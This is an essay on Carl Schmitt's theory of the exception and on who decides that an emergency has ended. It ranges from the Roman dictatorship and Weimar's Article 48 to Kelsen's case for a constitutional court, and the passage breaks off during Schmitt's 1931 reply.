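# Carl Schmitt's Theory of the Exception and the Question of Who Decides That an Emergency Is Over

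## Declaring, using and ending emergency powers before 1921

A state of emergency is a legal condition in which a government may do things that the law forbids in ordinary times, such as detaining people without charge, ruling by decree or closing newspapers. Legal systems have provided for such conditions since the Roman Republic, under many names, including dictatorship, martial law, state of siege and state of exception. People have to decide that an emergency exists, what to do about it, and when it is over, at which point the extra powers lapse. In *The Rule of Law in Times of Crisis*, the legal theorist Andrej Zwitter (2012) sorts the constitutional rules on emergencies in the same way, into rules for "initiation, execution and termination".

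Lawyers and politicians tend to give the ending decision the least thought, because the end of an emergency usually isn't marked by a visible event like a river flooding a city or an army crossing a border. Zwitter admits that it "sounds trivial" to require emergency powers to stop when their cause stops, but he argues that the emergency consists of an event's effects, which can long outlast the event. Epidemics and wrecked infrastructure may still threaten the population after floodwater has drained away. So reasonable people can disagree for months about whether the danger has passed.

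The person who holds emergency powers also has more reason to keep them than to give them up. He often has the best information about the danger, and he keeps the powers by doing nothing. He will be blamed if he lifts the emergency too early and the trouble returns, but it is hard to prove that he lifted it a year too late.

Zwitter presents the jurists Carl Schmitt and Hans Kelsen as holding opposite positions on whether an emergency lies inside or outside the legal order. Schmitt (1888–1985) was a German constitutional lawyer who from 1915 served on the military staff that administered martial law in Munich, according to Michael Hoelzl and Graham Ward's introduction to his *Dictatorship* (2014). In 1922 he claimed that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception, and that the sovereign also decides whether normal conditions have returned. He joined the Nazi party in 1933 and the next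 year defended in print the killings Hitler ordered in the purge of June 1934.

Kelsen (1881–1973), an Austrian, drafted much of Austria's 1920 constitution and served on its constitutional court. He held that the state is the same thing as its legal order, so any power an official has, including emergency power, must rest on a legal rule. In 1933 the Nazi government removed him from his professorship at Cologne.

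### The Roman dictatorship

After expelling their kings, the Romans gave the highest office to two consuls, who served for a year and could each veto the other. This guarded against tyranny but risked deadlock. Van den Berge explains in *Roman Dictatorship* that the remedy was the dictatorship, in which one man took supreme command in civil and military matters in times of extreme danger, and no colleague could block him.

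A Roman consul named the dictator, usually on the Senate's advice. In an emergency a praetor (the magistrate ranking below the consuls) could name him instead, and according to the ancient-history site Livius nobody could veto the choice. So one office judged that an emergency existed and chose the dictator, while another used the power.

The dictator also received a defined task. Early on this was usually a war, but consuls also named dictators to hold elections, put down sedition, or hammer a ritual nail into a temple wall against pestilence. His authority was close to absolute within that task, but he needed the Senate's direction to act outside it and its consent to draw on the treasury. Livius puts the term at six months at most, half a consul's year, and custom obliged the dictator to resign earlier if he finished the task before then.

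The dictator himself, then, judged whether he had done the job. If he judged badly or dishonestly, his powers still ended after six months. With such a limit, which modern lawyers call a sunset clause, nobody has to establish that the danger has passed. But a date fixed in advance bears no relation to the danger and may fall in the middle of a siege. A limit also does little if the people in power can simply renew the emergency. Zwitter cites Egypt, where governments declared the emergency afresh before each legal limit expired, from 1967 to 1980 and again from 1981 to 2012.

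Scholars disagree about how much the six-month limit on Roman dictators mattered. Rome used the office at least 85 times in three centuries, according to Wilson in *Dictator*, yet no dictator turned it against the constitution until the first century BC. Historians have usually credited the strict application of formal limits, above all the six-month term. De Wilde (2012), in *The Dictator's Trust*, credits informal constraints instead, and van den Berge agrees. Some of the ancient evidence points the same way. Recorded practice does not fit a strict six-month rule, and the historian Livy has one dictator object to such a limit as a novelty. If de Wilde is right, a modern drafter who copies the Roman time limit may be copying the less important constraint.

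Legislation could also remove the time limit. In 82 BC a special law made the general Sulla dictator for an indefinite period, and Julius Caesar's term went from one year in 46 BC to life, as Schmitt recorded in a 1926 reference entry on dictatorship that Endnotes has published in English. Van den Berge notes that Machiavelli refused to count Caesar as a true dictator, because a true dictator held office for a limited time and could do nothing to diminish the state, such as taking authority away from the Senate or the people.

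### State-of-siege laws

In the Endnotes entry Schmitt dates the modern, general use of the word "dictatorship" to the French Revolution. Constitutional lawyers had come to regard the separation of legislative, executive and judicial power as essential to any constitution. An emergency regime suspended that separation, and they wanted the exceptional powers defined exactly. Out of this came a special type of nineteenth-century statute on the state of war, siege or emergency. Schmitt names the French law of 9 August 1849 and the Prussian law of 4 June 1851 as typical. Under such laws:

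- executive power passed to a military commander or a civil commissioner, who could issue decrees;
- the authorities could suspend certain constitutional protections, among them personal freedom, the inviolability of the home, and freedom of the press and of association;
- crimes such as murder and sedition carried heavier penalties;
- special courts, including military ones, could try cases.

With a list like this, legislators settle much of the argument about using emergency powers before an emergency. A commander had no legal ground for powers outside the list. But even an exact list does not by itself determine when those powers expire.

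It also does not bind people whose power comes from somewhere else. According to Hoelzl and Ward, by the end of 1916 the generals Hindenburg and Ludendorff had taken charge of the war, Germany's foreign and domestic policy, and the appointment and dismissal of chancellors. No siege law had given them this power. In those same years, Schmitt wrote two essays on the legality of the state of siege while helping to run one. From that work he drew a distinction between a law, which is general and lasting, and a "measure", which an authority takes to deal with a particular crisis. The word "measures" soon appeared in the emergency clause of Germany's first republican constitution.

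### Article 48 of the Weimar constitution

The National Assembly adopted that constitution on 31 July 1919 by 262 votes to 75, and President Friedrich Ebert signed it on 11 August, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Weimar Constitution* (1919). The Assembly had debated it during a year of emergencies, including street fighting in Berlin and a short-lived soviet republic in Munich. Hugo Preuß, a liberal constitutional lawyer, wrote most of the text.

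Article 48 has five paragraphs, which University of Würzburg's *Die Verfassung des Deutschen Reichs* (1919) reproduces in German. Under the opening paragraph the president could use the army to compel a state (a *Land*, such as Prussia or Bavaria) to carry out its duties to the Reich, as Germany still called itself. The famous paragraph is the next one. If public safety and order were seriously disturbed or endangered, the president could "take the necessary measures" to restore them (in the English of Constitute Project's *Germany Prussia 1919* (1919)), with armed force if he needed it. For this purpose he could temporarily suspend seven fundamental rights, wholly or in part:

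| Article | Right |
|---|---|
| 114 | Personal liberty |
| 115 | Inviolability of the home |
| 117 | Secrecy of post, telegraph and telephone |
| 118 | Free expression |
| 123 | Peaceful assembly |
| 124 | Forming associations |
| 153 | Private property |

The president therefore decided that an emergency existed. The condition depended on *security* and *public order*, which are broad terms, and *Origines constitutionnelles* (2020) points out how much room they left for interpretation. Under Article 50, his orders were all invalid unless the chancellor or the competent minister countersigned them and so took responsibility, but Article 53 let him appoint and dismiss the chancellor.

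The president also decided what to do. The phrase "necessary measures" is very open compared with the Prussian law of 1851. The drafters seem to have meant it as a stopgap, because the closing paragraph of Article 48 left the details to a later statute, but the Reichstag never passed one. Schmitt wrote in 1926 that the president could therefore take whatever measures the circumstances required, without the usual limits of emergency laws. He gave examples from the autumn of 1923, when the government declared a military state of emergency in Saxony and Thuringia. The military commander forbade the Saxon parliament to meet, and a government commissioner dismissed Saxon ministers. Lawyers also disputed whether the seven rights limited the president's power, and Schmitt read that power more broadly than most of them.

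The drafters were firmer about how emergency measures would end. The president had to inform the Reichstag of his measures immediately, and the measures "are to be revoked upon demand made by the Reichstag". A simple majority was enough (Article 32). The text did not require the deputies to show that the danger had passed or to give any other reason, so they could end the measures because they thought the emergency was over, because they thought there had never been one, or because they disliked the decrees.

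This was an improvement on leaving the question to the holder of the power, and it shows that the drafters had considered the problem. A state government that took provisional measures in urgent cases was under tighter control, since either the president or the Reichstag could demand their repeal.

There were three weaknesses, though. One was that measures under Article 48 continued by default. The article contained no time limit beyond the word "temporarily", which applied to the suspension of rights. If nobody acted, the measures stayed in force, whereas a Roman dictatorship, at least on the traditional account, would have lapsed. A Reichstag too divided to assemble a majority therefore in effect consented to them.

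Another question was how the Reichstag could enforce an end to emergency measures. The German text requires the measures to be put out of force on the Reichstag's demand, which leaves formal repeal to the executive, although some English versions have the Reichstag annul them by its own vote. If a president refused, the Reichstag could bring down his chancellor with a vote of no confidence (Article 54). Its remedies against the president himself were drastic and slow. It could impeach him before the High Court, by the majority needed to amend the constitution, or it could ask the people, by a two-thirds vote of its own, to remove him. If the people voted against removal, he began a new term and the Reichstag was dissolved (Article 43).

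The most serious weakness lay outside Article 48, in Article 25, which allowed the president to dissolve the Reichstag. According to Gewerkschaftsgeschichte, a site on trade-union history, the deputies could therefore repeal an emergency decree only under the threat of losing their seats. A new election had to be held within sixty days, and the new Reichstag had to meet within thirty days after that, so as much as three months could pass with no Reichstag sitting. During that time the president's measures could stand, and nobody could make the demand that would end them. A standing committee guarded parliament's rights between sessions, but it had only an investigating committee's powers to hear evidence and call for files.

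Article 25 let the president dissolve the Reichstag "only once upon the same ground", so the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Article 48* overstates his power slightly in describing him as free to call elections at will. But no article clearly provided for a ruling on whether a ground was really new. The High Court heard disputes within a state, between states, and between a state and the Reich, but short of impeachment it had no power to settle one between the president and the Reichstag. Like any presidential order, a dissolution needed a minister's countersignature, but the president appointed the chancellor, who could supply it. The chancellor needed the Reichstag's confidence to stay in office, but a dissolved Reichstag could not withdraw it. From 1930 President Hindenburg and his chancellors used Articles 48 and 25 together.

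## Schmitt's argument of 1921 and 1922

Schmitt published *Dictatorship*, a history of exceptional powers from Rome onwards, in 1921. *Political Theology*, a much shorter and more combative book, followed in March 1922. In *Dictatorship*, who ends an emergency depends on who gave the dictator his power, whereas in *Political Theology* the sovereign always ends it.

### Two kinds of dictatorship

"Dictatorship" was a popular and loosely used catchword at the time. Schmitt complained that political writers had applied it to Napoleon, Bismarck, Disraeli and Pope Pius IX, while Marxists were quarrelling over whether a whole class could be a dictator. He wanted a definition that lawyers could use. On his account, a dictator sets the law aside to achieve a particular result, such as defeating a rebellion, and what he may do depends only on what that result requires. Someone who rules without law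 and does not aim at a result that would make him unnecessary is a despot. Every dictatorship in Schmitt's sense is therefore supposed to end, so it matters who can say that the result has been achieved.

Schmitt took his model of the older kind of dictator from Jean Bodin, the sixteenth-century French jurist with whom the modern theory of sovereignty begins. Bodin contrasted the regular official with the commissar. A law creates the official's post, which outlasts him, and he has something like a right to hold it. The commissar has only an order to carry out a specific task. His commission ends when the task is done, and the person who gave it can cancel it at any time. Bodin classed the Roman dictator as a commissar, along with ambassadors and meat inspectors.

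In what Schmitt called commissarial dictatorship, an existing authority delegates exceptional power to someone who uses it to protect the existing constitution. The dictator may override other people's legal rights where he judges that the situation demands it, and he may suspend the constitution to protect it, but not abolish it. Schmitt cites Abraham Lincoln's argument that a government may have to suspend the constitution for a while to save it. The dictator does not decide how long he stays, because whoever appointed him also ends his task.

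Jurists had disputed for centuries whether this fitted even the Roman case. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius held that a Roman dictator was sovereign during his term because nobody could make him resign, and that the shortness of the term made no difference to the kind of power he held. In 1642 the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes proposed a test. If the people may assemble during the dictator's term without his consent, he is only their first servant, and they can dismiss him early. Otherwise, he is a monarch until the term ends. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes called the dictator a temporary monarch.

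The Weimar president could dissolve the Reichstag, but he could not lawfully stop the election that followed. By Hobbes's test he was therefore a servant of the people, although he could choose a period of weeks in which nobody could recall him.

A power of recall also fails if the commissar turns on the body that holds it. Schmitt's example is Oliver Cromwell. The Long Parliament made Cromwell commander of all troops in England, Scotland and Ireland, which Schmitt classes as a commissarial dictatorship. On 20 April 1653 Cromwell dissolved the parliament. His commission should have lapsed with the body that gave it to him. Instead, in Schmitt's judgement, he became sovereign, and he said that his power came from God.

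The newer kind is sovereign dictatorship. The dictator wants to abolish the whole existing constitution, and uses exceptional power to create conditions in which a new one can apply. Since he can't claim authority from a constitution he is abolishing, or from one that doesn't exist yet, he claims to act for the people. Schmitt draws on Emmanuel Sieyès, a theorist of the French Revolution, who held that the people have a "constituent power" to give themselves any constitution they like and that no existing constitution can bind them.

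Schmitt's main example is the National Convention, which met on 20 September 1792 to write a constitution for France. It finished one in June 1793, and the voters accepted it, so the Convention had done what it was elected to do. But France was at war and facing revolts at home, and on 10 October 1793 the Convention declared that the government would be "revolutionary" until peace came. This suspended the new constitution, which never took effect. Neither the Convention's mandate nor the constitution provided for a suspension. The Convention appealed directly to the people, maintaining that war and counter-revolution were preventing them from exercising their power.

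Formally, the people could have told the Convention that the danger had passed, since it claimed to be their agent. But Schmitt, following Sieyès, holds that the people have no definite will until their representatives form one for them. The Convention therefore answered to a principal who could speak only through it. As Schmitt puts it, such a dictator "dictates to his superior" while still deriving his authority from that superior.

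The committees under the Convention, by contrast, legally acted only on its mandate. This was true even of the Committee of Public Safety, which Robespierre dominated, although for three months in 1794 the Convention passed whatever the Committee proposed. That July the Convention overthrew Robespierre. It could end the Committee's power, but no higher body had that authority over the Convention.

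Schmitt insisted that a sovereign dictatorship, unlike the rule of a king, was only a "transition". In his 1926 entry on dictatorship he gave a milder example, a national assembly that holds unlimited power between a revolution and the start of the constitution it is writing. The assembly that wrote the Weimar constitution fits that description, and it finished its work in six months. But the assembly itself ends such a dictatorship, and if it stalls, as the Convention did, nobody else has the legal power to step in.

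### The argument of *Political Theology*

Schmitt's *Political Theology* (1922) begins, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." In German as in English, "decides on" could mean deciding whether there is an exception or what to do about one. Tracy Strong, a political theorist who wrote the foreword to the English edition, argues that Schmitt meant both and thought neither made sense without the other.

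Schmitt uses "exception" for something more drastic than the emergencies that most emergency laws cover. He says that not every police measure or emergency decree counts as one. In a state of exception, someone has authority that is unlimited in principle, and the entire existing legal order is suspended. He distinguishes this from anarchy because the state and a kind of order continue.

His argument in the first chapter goes roughly as follows:

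1. Legal rules presuppose a normal situation. Judges and officials can apply a rule only where daily life is regular enough for it to fit. "There exists no norm that is applicable to chaos."
2. No rule can specify an extreme emergency in advance. A legislator can write "danger to the existence of the state", but he can't foresee which facts will amount to such a danger or which measures will end it.
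3. So the most that a constitution can do is to name who may act.
4. If nobody can check or obstruct that person, he decides both that there is an emergency and what to do about it. He is the sovereign. He stands outside the ordinary legal order, because he can suspend the whole constitution, and yet he belongs to it, because the decision to suspend it is his.
5. Since law needs a normal situation, somebody has to decide whether there is one. The sovereign is the person who "definitely decides whether this normal situation actually exists".

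Schmitt's sovereign "definitely" decides whether conditions are normal, meaning that he decides conclusively and nobody can reopen the question. An emergency begins when the sovereign finds that conditions have stopped being normal and ends when he finds that they are normal again. Schmitt offers no test for this finding, sets no deadline for it, and names nobody else who could make it. This is self-certification, because only the holder of exceptional powers assesses whether the reason for them still exists.

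Scholars disagree about how *Political Theology* fits with *Dictatorship*, published the year before. According to Strong, the political theorist John McCormick thinks that Schmitt repudiated much of what was valuable in the earlier book. Strong himself thinks that Schmitt was describing what makes both kinds of dictatorship possible. The two books fit together for an absolute monarchy, where the king decides on the exception, sends out commissars and calls them back. A republic has no king, and only legal rules give anyone the power to recall a commissar. If the sovereign can suspend all the rules, he can suspend those as well. So McCormick seems to have the better case on the ending of emergencies, because the later book leaves out the commissar whom somebody else could dismiss.

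### Why normality needs a decision

Schmitt denies that anyone can tell just by looking whether normal conditions have returned, so someone has to decide. His reason comes from his reading of Samuel von Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century theorist of natural law. In a civil conflict every party claims to want the public good, and the parties fight over what it requires in the case at hand. Schmitt adds that public order and security look very different depending on whether the judge is, for example, "a militaristic bureaucracy", a self-governing body "controlled by the spirit of commercialism" or a radical party organisation.

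A month after an armed uprising in a city, an army staff might count surrendered rifles and quiet streets and report that order had returned. A council of merchants might want to see the trains running, the banks open and the courts enforcing debts. A radical party might see those same things as the disorder it had set out to abolish, and consider the emergency over only when the factories had new owners. All three could accept every figure in the police reports and still disagree about whether the city was back to normal.

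This observation explains why people go on arguing about whether an emergency is over even when they have the same information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* (2010) concludes that where social groups disagree about what is normal, the sovereign has to side with one of them against the others, and is likely to create his version of normality by suppressing people who hold a different one.

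But the observation doesn't support Schmitt's conclusion that whoever holds the emergency powers should decide when the emergency is over. If the answer depends so heavily on who gives it, a country has good reason to choose carefully who decides. An army staff may have a narrow idea of order, and it also loses its powers on the day it reports that order has returned.

### Schmitt's reply to time limits and mutual control

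Schmitt expected liberal lawyers to object that constitutions can limit emergency powers. He lists the usual methods: having several authorities control one another, setting a date on which the powers expire, or listing all the powers in law, as the state-of-siege laws do. He replies in a single sentence that such limits would make the question of sovereignty seem "less significant" but would not eliminate it.

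Schmitt doesn't spell out the reply, but we can reconstruct it. Suppose an emergency law expires after six months, and on the last day rebels hold half the country. The government might give up its powers and perhaps lose the war, it might ignore the date, or parliament might renew the law. In each case some person or group has decided how to treat the deadline, and if the danger is great enough, the date alone won't stop anyone.

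That is true, but "less significant" is a large concession. With a deadline, a government that wants to keep its powers must either ask publicly for a renewal or openly break the law. And if parliament decides on the renewal, the person using the powers doesn't decide whether they continue, which is what the drafters of the limit wanted.

Schmitt also defines his terms so that no emergency could count against his theory. A state of exception, for him, involves unlimited authority, so an emergency whose time limit holds was never an exception, and one whose limit breaks proves him right. Schmitt says that whether the extreme exception can be banished from the world "is not a juristic question" and that people's answers depend on their philosophical convictions. He may be right about the most extreme case imaginable, but historians can count how often the holders of emergency powers break through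 deadlines and parliamentary controls.

Schmitt applied the same reasoning to Article 48. He saw the Reichstag's right to demand an end to the president's measures as a typical liberal attempt to avoid the question of sovereignty by dividing up powers. He thought the powers themselves were unlimited. If the president used them without any check, he wrote, they would amount to the power that Article 14 of the French royal charter had given the king, which made the king sovereign. So in 1922 Schmitt thought the Reichstag's check kept the president from being sovereign, as long as the check worked.

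### Naming a decider without making him unlimited

In the second chapter Schmitt argues that someone's authority must come before the legal rule. A rule sets out how to decide a case but not who should decide it, and without a settled judge anybody could claim to have the right answer. He quotes Hobbes's maxim that authority, not truth, makes law, and calls Hobbes the classic "decisionist", someone who holds that a legal order rests finally on a person's decision and not on a rule.

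An obvious objection to Schmitt is that legal systems are full of rules about who decides. Lawyers call these norms of competence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises them against him. For any rule about what officials must do, the law can include another that says which person or court interprets and applies it. Article 48 was a norm of competence because it named the president. Schmitt had accepted this in his first chapter, where he held that the only thing a constitution could do about an emergency was name a person. Yet in the second he criticises John Locke for failing to see that the law "does not designate to whom it gives authority". He may only have meant that a rule about what to decide does not also specify who decides, which is correct, but legislators can write a second rule that does.

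A rule that names someone can also limit what he may decide and for how long, and specify who may dismiss him. A court with the final say on whether a decree is valid doesn't thereby gain the power to issue decrees. The law could therefore name one person to declare an emergency and another to end it, and Schmitt's third step gives no reason against doing so.

Schmitt could go further and ask who decides when the rules that assign authority are themselves unclear. He says that disputes about sovereignty have always been about matters for which nobody had been made responsible. Such gaps do occur, and they can be dangerous in a crisis. But courts, ministers and parliaments fill many of them by argument and precedent, without gaining the power to suspend the constitution.

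His deeper answer is that norms of competence are rules, and so they too need a normal situation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's reconstruction of his reasoning, officials who kept applying the law as usual during a complete breakdown would produce haphazard results and obstruct anyone trying to restore order. So somebody must be able to suspend the law. Whoever can in fact do that, and restore normality by force, is sovereign, whether or not the constitution mentions him.

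One weakness of this answer is that normality comes in degrees. Schmitt himself had explained in *Dictatorship* that a government can suspend a constitution in part of a country while it still applies in the rest. Some rules also need much less order than others. Commercial law requires working banks, courts and a postal service, while a rule that a decree lapses after six months requires only some officials who are willing to check the date.

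The answer is even weaker when it comes to ending an emergency. Schmitt's second step depends on the fact that nobody can foresee an emergency, but by the time people ask whether one is over, they know a great deal about it. A parliament that could never have listed the signs of an unknown future crisis may be quite able, three months into a real one, to list what would count as its end, such as a ceasefire that lasts sixty days or rail traffic back above a certain level. If the crisis changes character, parliament will have to revise the list, but it will be working from evidence.

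The appeal to chaos also loses its force as order returns. If the deputies can meet and debate whether the emergency is over, there is enough order for a rule that lets them decide. If fighting prevents them from meeting, few people will claim that the emergency is over. The case is harder when the deputies can't meet because the holder of the emergency powers has dissolved parliament or arrested them. Then he is the obstacle, and Schmitt's premise about rules and chaos does not justify him.

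Locke started from the same premise, that lawmakers can't foresee everything, but reached a different conclusion. He allowed the executive to act without a rule in cases lawmakers had not provided for. As Schmitt reports in *Dictatorship*, this freedom lasted only until the legislature could meet. A year later, in *Political Theology*, Schmitt wrote that Locke's theory of the constitutional state had no place for the exception. It would have been fairer to say that Locke allowed for the exception and said when it should end.

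### States in which nobody can suspend the law

If every legal order rested on a sovereign in Schmitt's sense, a country without one would have no law. But the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that in many Western democracies nobody seems able to successfully suspend all of the law. Although these countries may be badly prepared for a radical emergency, it would be very odd to say that they have no legal order when their courts sit every day and people pay their taxes.

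The encyclopedia concludes that Schmitt must have been making a claim about when law is legitimate, rather than when it exists. On this reading, law is no longer legitimate once there is no sovereign to guarantee the normal conditions that make its results predictable. This claim is more defensible, but it needs its own argument. If a country's law has worked predictably for decades without such a guarantor, it's hard to see why its citizens should think it illegitimate because a catastrophe might one day overwhelm it.

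The move also conflicts with democracy, which Schmitt accepted as the only principle of legitimacy still available to a modern constitution. The sovereign in a democracy would have to be the citizens as a body. But millions of citizens can only decide something together by following rules about who votes and how to count the votes, and a Schmittian sovereign isn't supposed to be bound by rules. According to the encyclopedia, Schmitt responded by returning to the sovereign dictator of his 1921 book, who exercises the people's power to make a constitution. This is the worst of the available models for ending an emergency, since it was the one in which nobody else could end the dictator's task.

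### Three claims in one sentence

In "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," Schmitt asserts that somebody has to decide last, that this person is not bound by law, and that his decision makes it true that there is an emergency or that it is over. These three claims need separate arguments. Part of the sentence's appeal is that a reader can agree with it because of one claim and come away having accepted the other two.

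It is close to a truism that somebody has to decide last, but a useful one, because officials can't act until disputes stop. Schmitt refers to the legal doctrine of the faulty act of state, under which an official decision can be wrong and still valid. A court of last resort may misread a statute, for example, and its judgement is still binding. A decision to end an emergency must also be valid even if it is wrong, because soldiers and police have to know at any given time whether they may still search houses without a warrant. But the need for a final decision doesn't determine who should make it. It could be a president, a parliament or a court, and under a sunset clause the legislators have in effect decided in advance.

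Having the final decision doesn't free someone from the law. A judge whose ruling nobody can overturn still has a duty to apply the statute, and if she ignores it she acts unlawfully, even though no one can correct her. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart later emphasized this difference between a final decision and an infallible one. Schmitt neglects it. He writes that in the exception the decision "frees itself from all normative ties", and that from the point of view of the rules every decision "emanates from nothingness". But he has shown only that a rule never settles every detail of its own application. A phrase such as "public safety and order" leaves a president a great deal of room, but using it to jail a theatre critic over a bad review would clearly be a misapplication.

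Schmitt's claim that the decision itself ends the emergency would put that decision beyond criticism, but it is only partly true. When a president with the power to do so declares an emergency over, the declaration ends his emergency powers, but it doesn't disarm any rebels. Schmitt writes that the sovereign "produces and guarantees the situation in its totality", which could mean that he restores normal life with troops, police and money. Sovereigns sometimes manage that, and a confident announcement can help, since shopkeepers reopen when they expect their neighbours to. But then other people can check whether he has succeeded. To put the decision beyond criticism, Schmitt would need the stronger meaning, that things are normal because the sovereign says so. On that meaning, nobody could ever be right in saying that the sovereign had kept his powers too long.

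His example of the army staff, the merchants and the radical party does show that the question is partly a matter of choice. Somebody has to decide how much danger a country will accept before it calls its condition normal. A government can decide that ten riots a month is few enough, but newspapers can find out how many riots there were, unless the government has closed them.

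## Kelsen's reply, 1920 to 1931

Hans Kelsen had worked out much of his answer to Schmitt before Schmitt published *Political Theology* in 1922. In its second chapter, Schmitt attacked Kelsen's 1920 book on the problem of sovereignty. Kelsen returned to emergencies in a 1925 textbook. From 1929 to 1931, the two men argued directly over who should protect a constitution against the people who govern under it. This later dispute was more relevant to how emergencies end than their early exchange about what a state is, because it concerned whether a president who uses exceptional powers should also judge their use.

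### How a rule becomes valid

For Kelsen, a legal rule, or norm, is valid if a higher norm authorised someone to make it. If a policeman in Weimar Germany seizes a printing press, the owner has a legal duty to hand it over, which he wouldn't have if a burglar demanded it. Strength can't explain the difference, since the burglar may be better armed. Schmitt agreed, citing Rousseau's remark that the robber's pistol is also a kind of power. Kelsen's explanation is that the policeman has legal authority. A decree orders the seizure, and Article 48 of the constitution allows the president to issue such decrees.

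According to Vinx in *The Guardian of the Constitution*, an English edition of the later dispute, Kelsen took this view of law as a hierarchy from his pupil Adolf Merkl. At each level, somebody applies one norm and makes another. Deputies apply the constitution when they pass a statute, and a judge applies the statute when she orders a particular debtor to pay.

As Dyzenhaus explains in *Kelsen, Heller and Schmitt* (2015), no further norm makes the highest norm valid, so Kelsen says that its validity has to be assumed. He called this starting point the basic norm. Anyone who treats the policeman's order as law and the burglar's as a mere threat has already made this assumption, whether or not they approve of the constitution.

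Kelsen reasoned about the state in the same way. Georg Jellinek, his professor at Heidelberg according to Adair-Toteff (2025), held a "two-sided" theory in which the state was both a social fact (an organisation with power over people) and a legal person. This left open how the law could bind the state if the state was the highest power and made the law, a puzzle German jurists had struggled with for decades.

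Kelsen removed the puzzle by dropping the social side from legal theory. For a jurist, he argued, the state is the legal order. Only a person can seize a printing press, and lawyers ascribe the act to the state because a legal norm authorises it. If no norm does, the person has acted only for himself.

Schmitt wrote that in the exception the state suspends the law by virtue of what people call its right of self-preservation. This is possible only if the state exists apart from the law and can hold a right that no law has given it. On Kelsen's account there is no such state. There are only officials, who may override ordinary rules only if a norm such as Article 48 lets them, and only on its terms. Anyone who claims more than that may have good political reasons, and may even be right about the danger, but is making a political demand and not stating the law.

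Kelsen (1925) was blunter about motives in his textbook *Allgemeine Staatslehre* ("General Theory of the State"). He wrote that people who solemnly insist that the state must live usually want it to live in the way they think right, and they appeal to an emergency right to get this.

Schmitt had also observed that each group has its own idea of order, but Kelsen suspected the person who claims to be saving the state of promoting his own version. If Kelsen is right, an appeal to the state's survival has no natural end. Even after an uprising is over, the holder of emergency powers can go on saying that the state's life is in danger as long as it doesn't yet live as he would like.

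Kelsen's theory of validity gives less help with emergency powers that are written into law, because a rule's validity doesn't depend on its content. He maintained that every state is a *Rechtsstaat*, a state governed by law, because every state is a legal order. The theory excludes an unwritten right to rule in an emergency, but if a constitution allowed a dictator to rule by decree until he saw fit to stop, his decrees would be valid law. To argue against such a constitution, Kelsen needed reasons about how to design institutions, which he gave in 1929 and 1931.

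### Schmitt's objection

Schmitt wrote in *Political Theology* that "Kelsen solved the problem of the concept of sovereignty by negating it." He was referring to the end of the 1920 book, where Kelsen had called for jurists to suppress the concept radically. Dyzenhaus explains that Kelsen was discussing relations between states. Kelsen wanted states to see one another as equals under international law, and a state that thinks itself subject to no outside law can't do that. Schmitt took the remark to be about power inside a state, where it implies that nobody stands above the rules. That is a fair extension, because Kelsen believed this as well.

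Schmitt's main complaint was about Kelsen's treatment of all the norms in a country as one system that traces back to a single point. He wanted to know what makes them one, since the laws in force at any time come from different people who wrote them for different purposes. Schmitt thought only a command could hold them together. Kelsen said that jurists create this unity when they interpret the law. Schmitt replied that unity and purity are easy to achieve if one rejects as impure whatever doesn't fit.

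Schmitt had a point that a jurist's assumption doesn't keep a country together, and Kelsen's theory applies only where somebody has already set up an order that most people obey. But Kelsen deliberately separated the causes of obedience from the validity of rules, and he was not trying to explain how such orders arise. At the end of an emergency, it matters both whether a general's special powers have lapsed and whether his troops will go back to barracks when they have. Schmitt cared mostly about the troops. Yet a lieutenant deciding whether to keep obeying the general needs to know whether the powers have lapsed, and his decision helps determine how the troops behave.

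A constitution that provides for emergencies seems to allow the law to suspend itself, and Schmitt also asked how a norm could be valid except in one case that it can't define. Kelsen's hierarchy suggests an answer, which is that one part of the law can authorise an official to suspend another part. Article 48 allowed the president to suspend seven other articles, but not Article 48 itself. It remained in force while he used the power, as did the Reichstag's right to demand that he stop. A drafter who wants an emergency to end by law therefore has to ensure that the person who can suspend other rules can't suspend the rules for ending it.

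This answer doesn't cover Schmitt's own state of exception, in which the sovereign suspends the whole order. For Kelsen, if no norms remain, nobody has any authority, and the man giving orders is in the same position as the burglar.

### Kelsen's constitutional court

In 1928 Kelsen spoke in favour of constitutional courts at a meeting of the association of German professors of public law in Vienna. His paper, published in 1929, became the classic argument for a special court with the sole power to annul unconstitutional laws. Austria had adopted this type of court in 1920 with Kelsen's help, and Germany has one today.

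The argument builds on the hierarchy of norms. A tax office applies a tax law and may get it wrong, so everyone accepts that some higher authority should check its decisions. Deputies who pass a statute are also applying a law, the constitution. They have much more discretion than the tax office, but they too can overstep their limits. Vinx reports that Kelsen extended this reasoning to the high-level acts of governments. Kelsen argued that if nobody can annul an unconstitutional act, a country's highest law is, oddly, not fully binding.

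Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let the president suspend rights only "temporarily", but when the Reichstag was dissolved or divided, nobody had clear authority to rule that a suspension had lasted too long. By Kelsen's reasoning, the word "temporarily" was therefore not fully law.

Kelsen ruled out parliament as the body to check whether laws were constitutional, because he thought it "politically naive" to expect deputies to annul their own statutes (quoted in 3:16 AM's *Lars Vinx, The Guardian of the Constitution*). He also did not trust the head of state's signature as a safeguard. He traced that idea to the constitutional monarchies, where people regarded the king's consent to a law as proof that it was constitutional (Górnisiewicz 2021, *Dispute over the Guardian of the Constitution*). The remaining option was a body independent of both parliament and government.

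Kelsen knew that constitutional judges would have political opinions. He preferred open party influence to hidden influence, and suggested that parliament elect some of the judges in proportion to party strength. The experts in the other seats could then concentrate on the law. He also warned against filling a constitution with words such as "justice" that have no definite content. Judges applying such words could take power that the constitution's framers had meant for parliament.

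Germany had no court like Austria's. In 1925 its supreme civil and criminal court declared that judges could refuse to apply an unconstitutional statute in the case before them, but it could not strike the statute down for everyone. The High Court met only when there was a case. So when German lawyers discussed the "Austrian solution", they were discussing a reform that Germany might adopt.

### The president as guardian

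Schmitt answered in articles that he expanded into a book, *The Guardian of the Constitution*, in 1931. He argued that a court acts as a court only when it applies rules whose content is already settled. In a burglary trial, the penal code defines the crime in advance, and the judge compares the facts with that definition. Constitutions, however, are compromises between opposing parties, who often use vague phrases to hide what they couldn't agree on. In Schmitt's view, a court that decides what such a phrase means makes a new rule and so acts as a legislator. Sometimes two constitutional articles conflict, and the hierarchy of norms can't settle which prevails because both have the same rank.

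Schmitt dismissed the hierarchy of norms as a metaphor. In his view, one norm can't guard another, and only people can be superior or subordinate to one another. He also noted that constitutional court judges are hard to remove, and called them an "aristocracy of the robe" that fitted badly with democracy.

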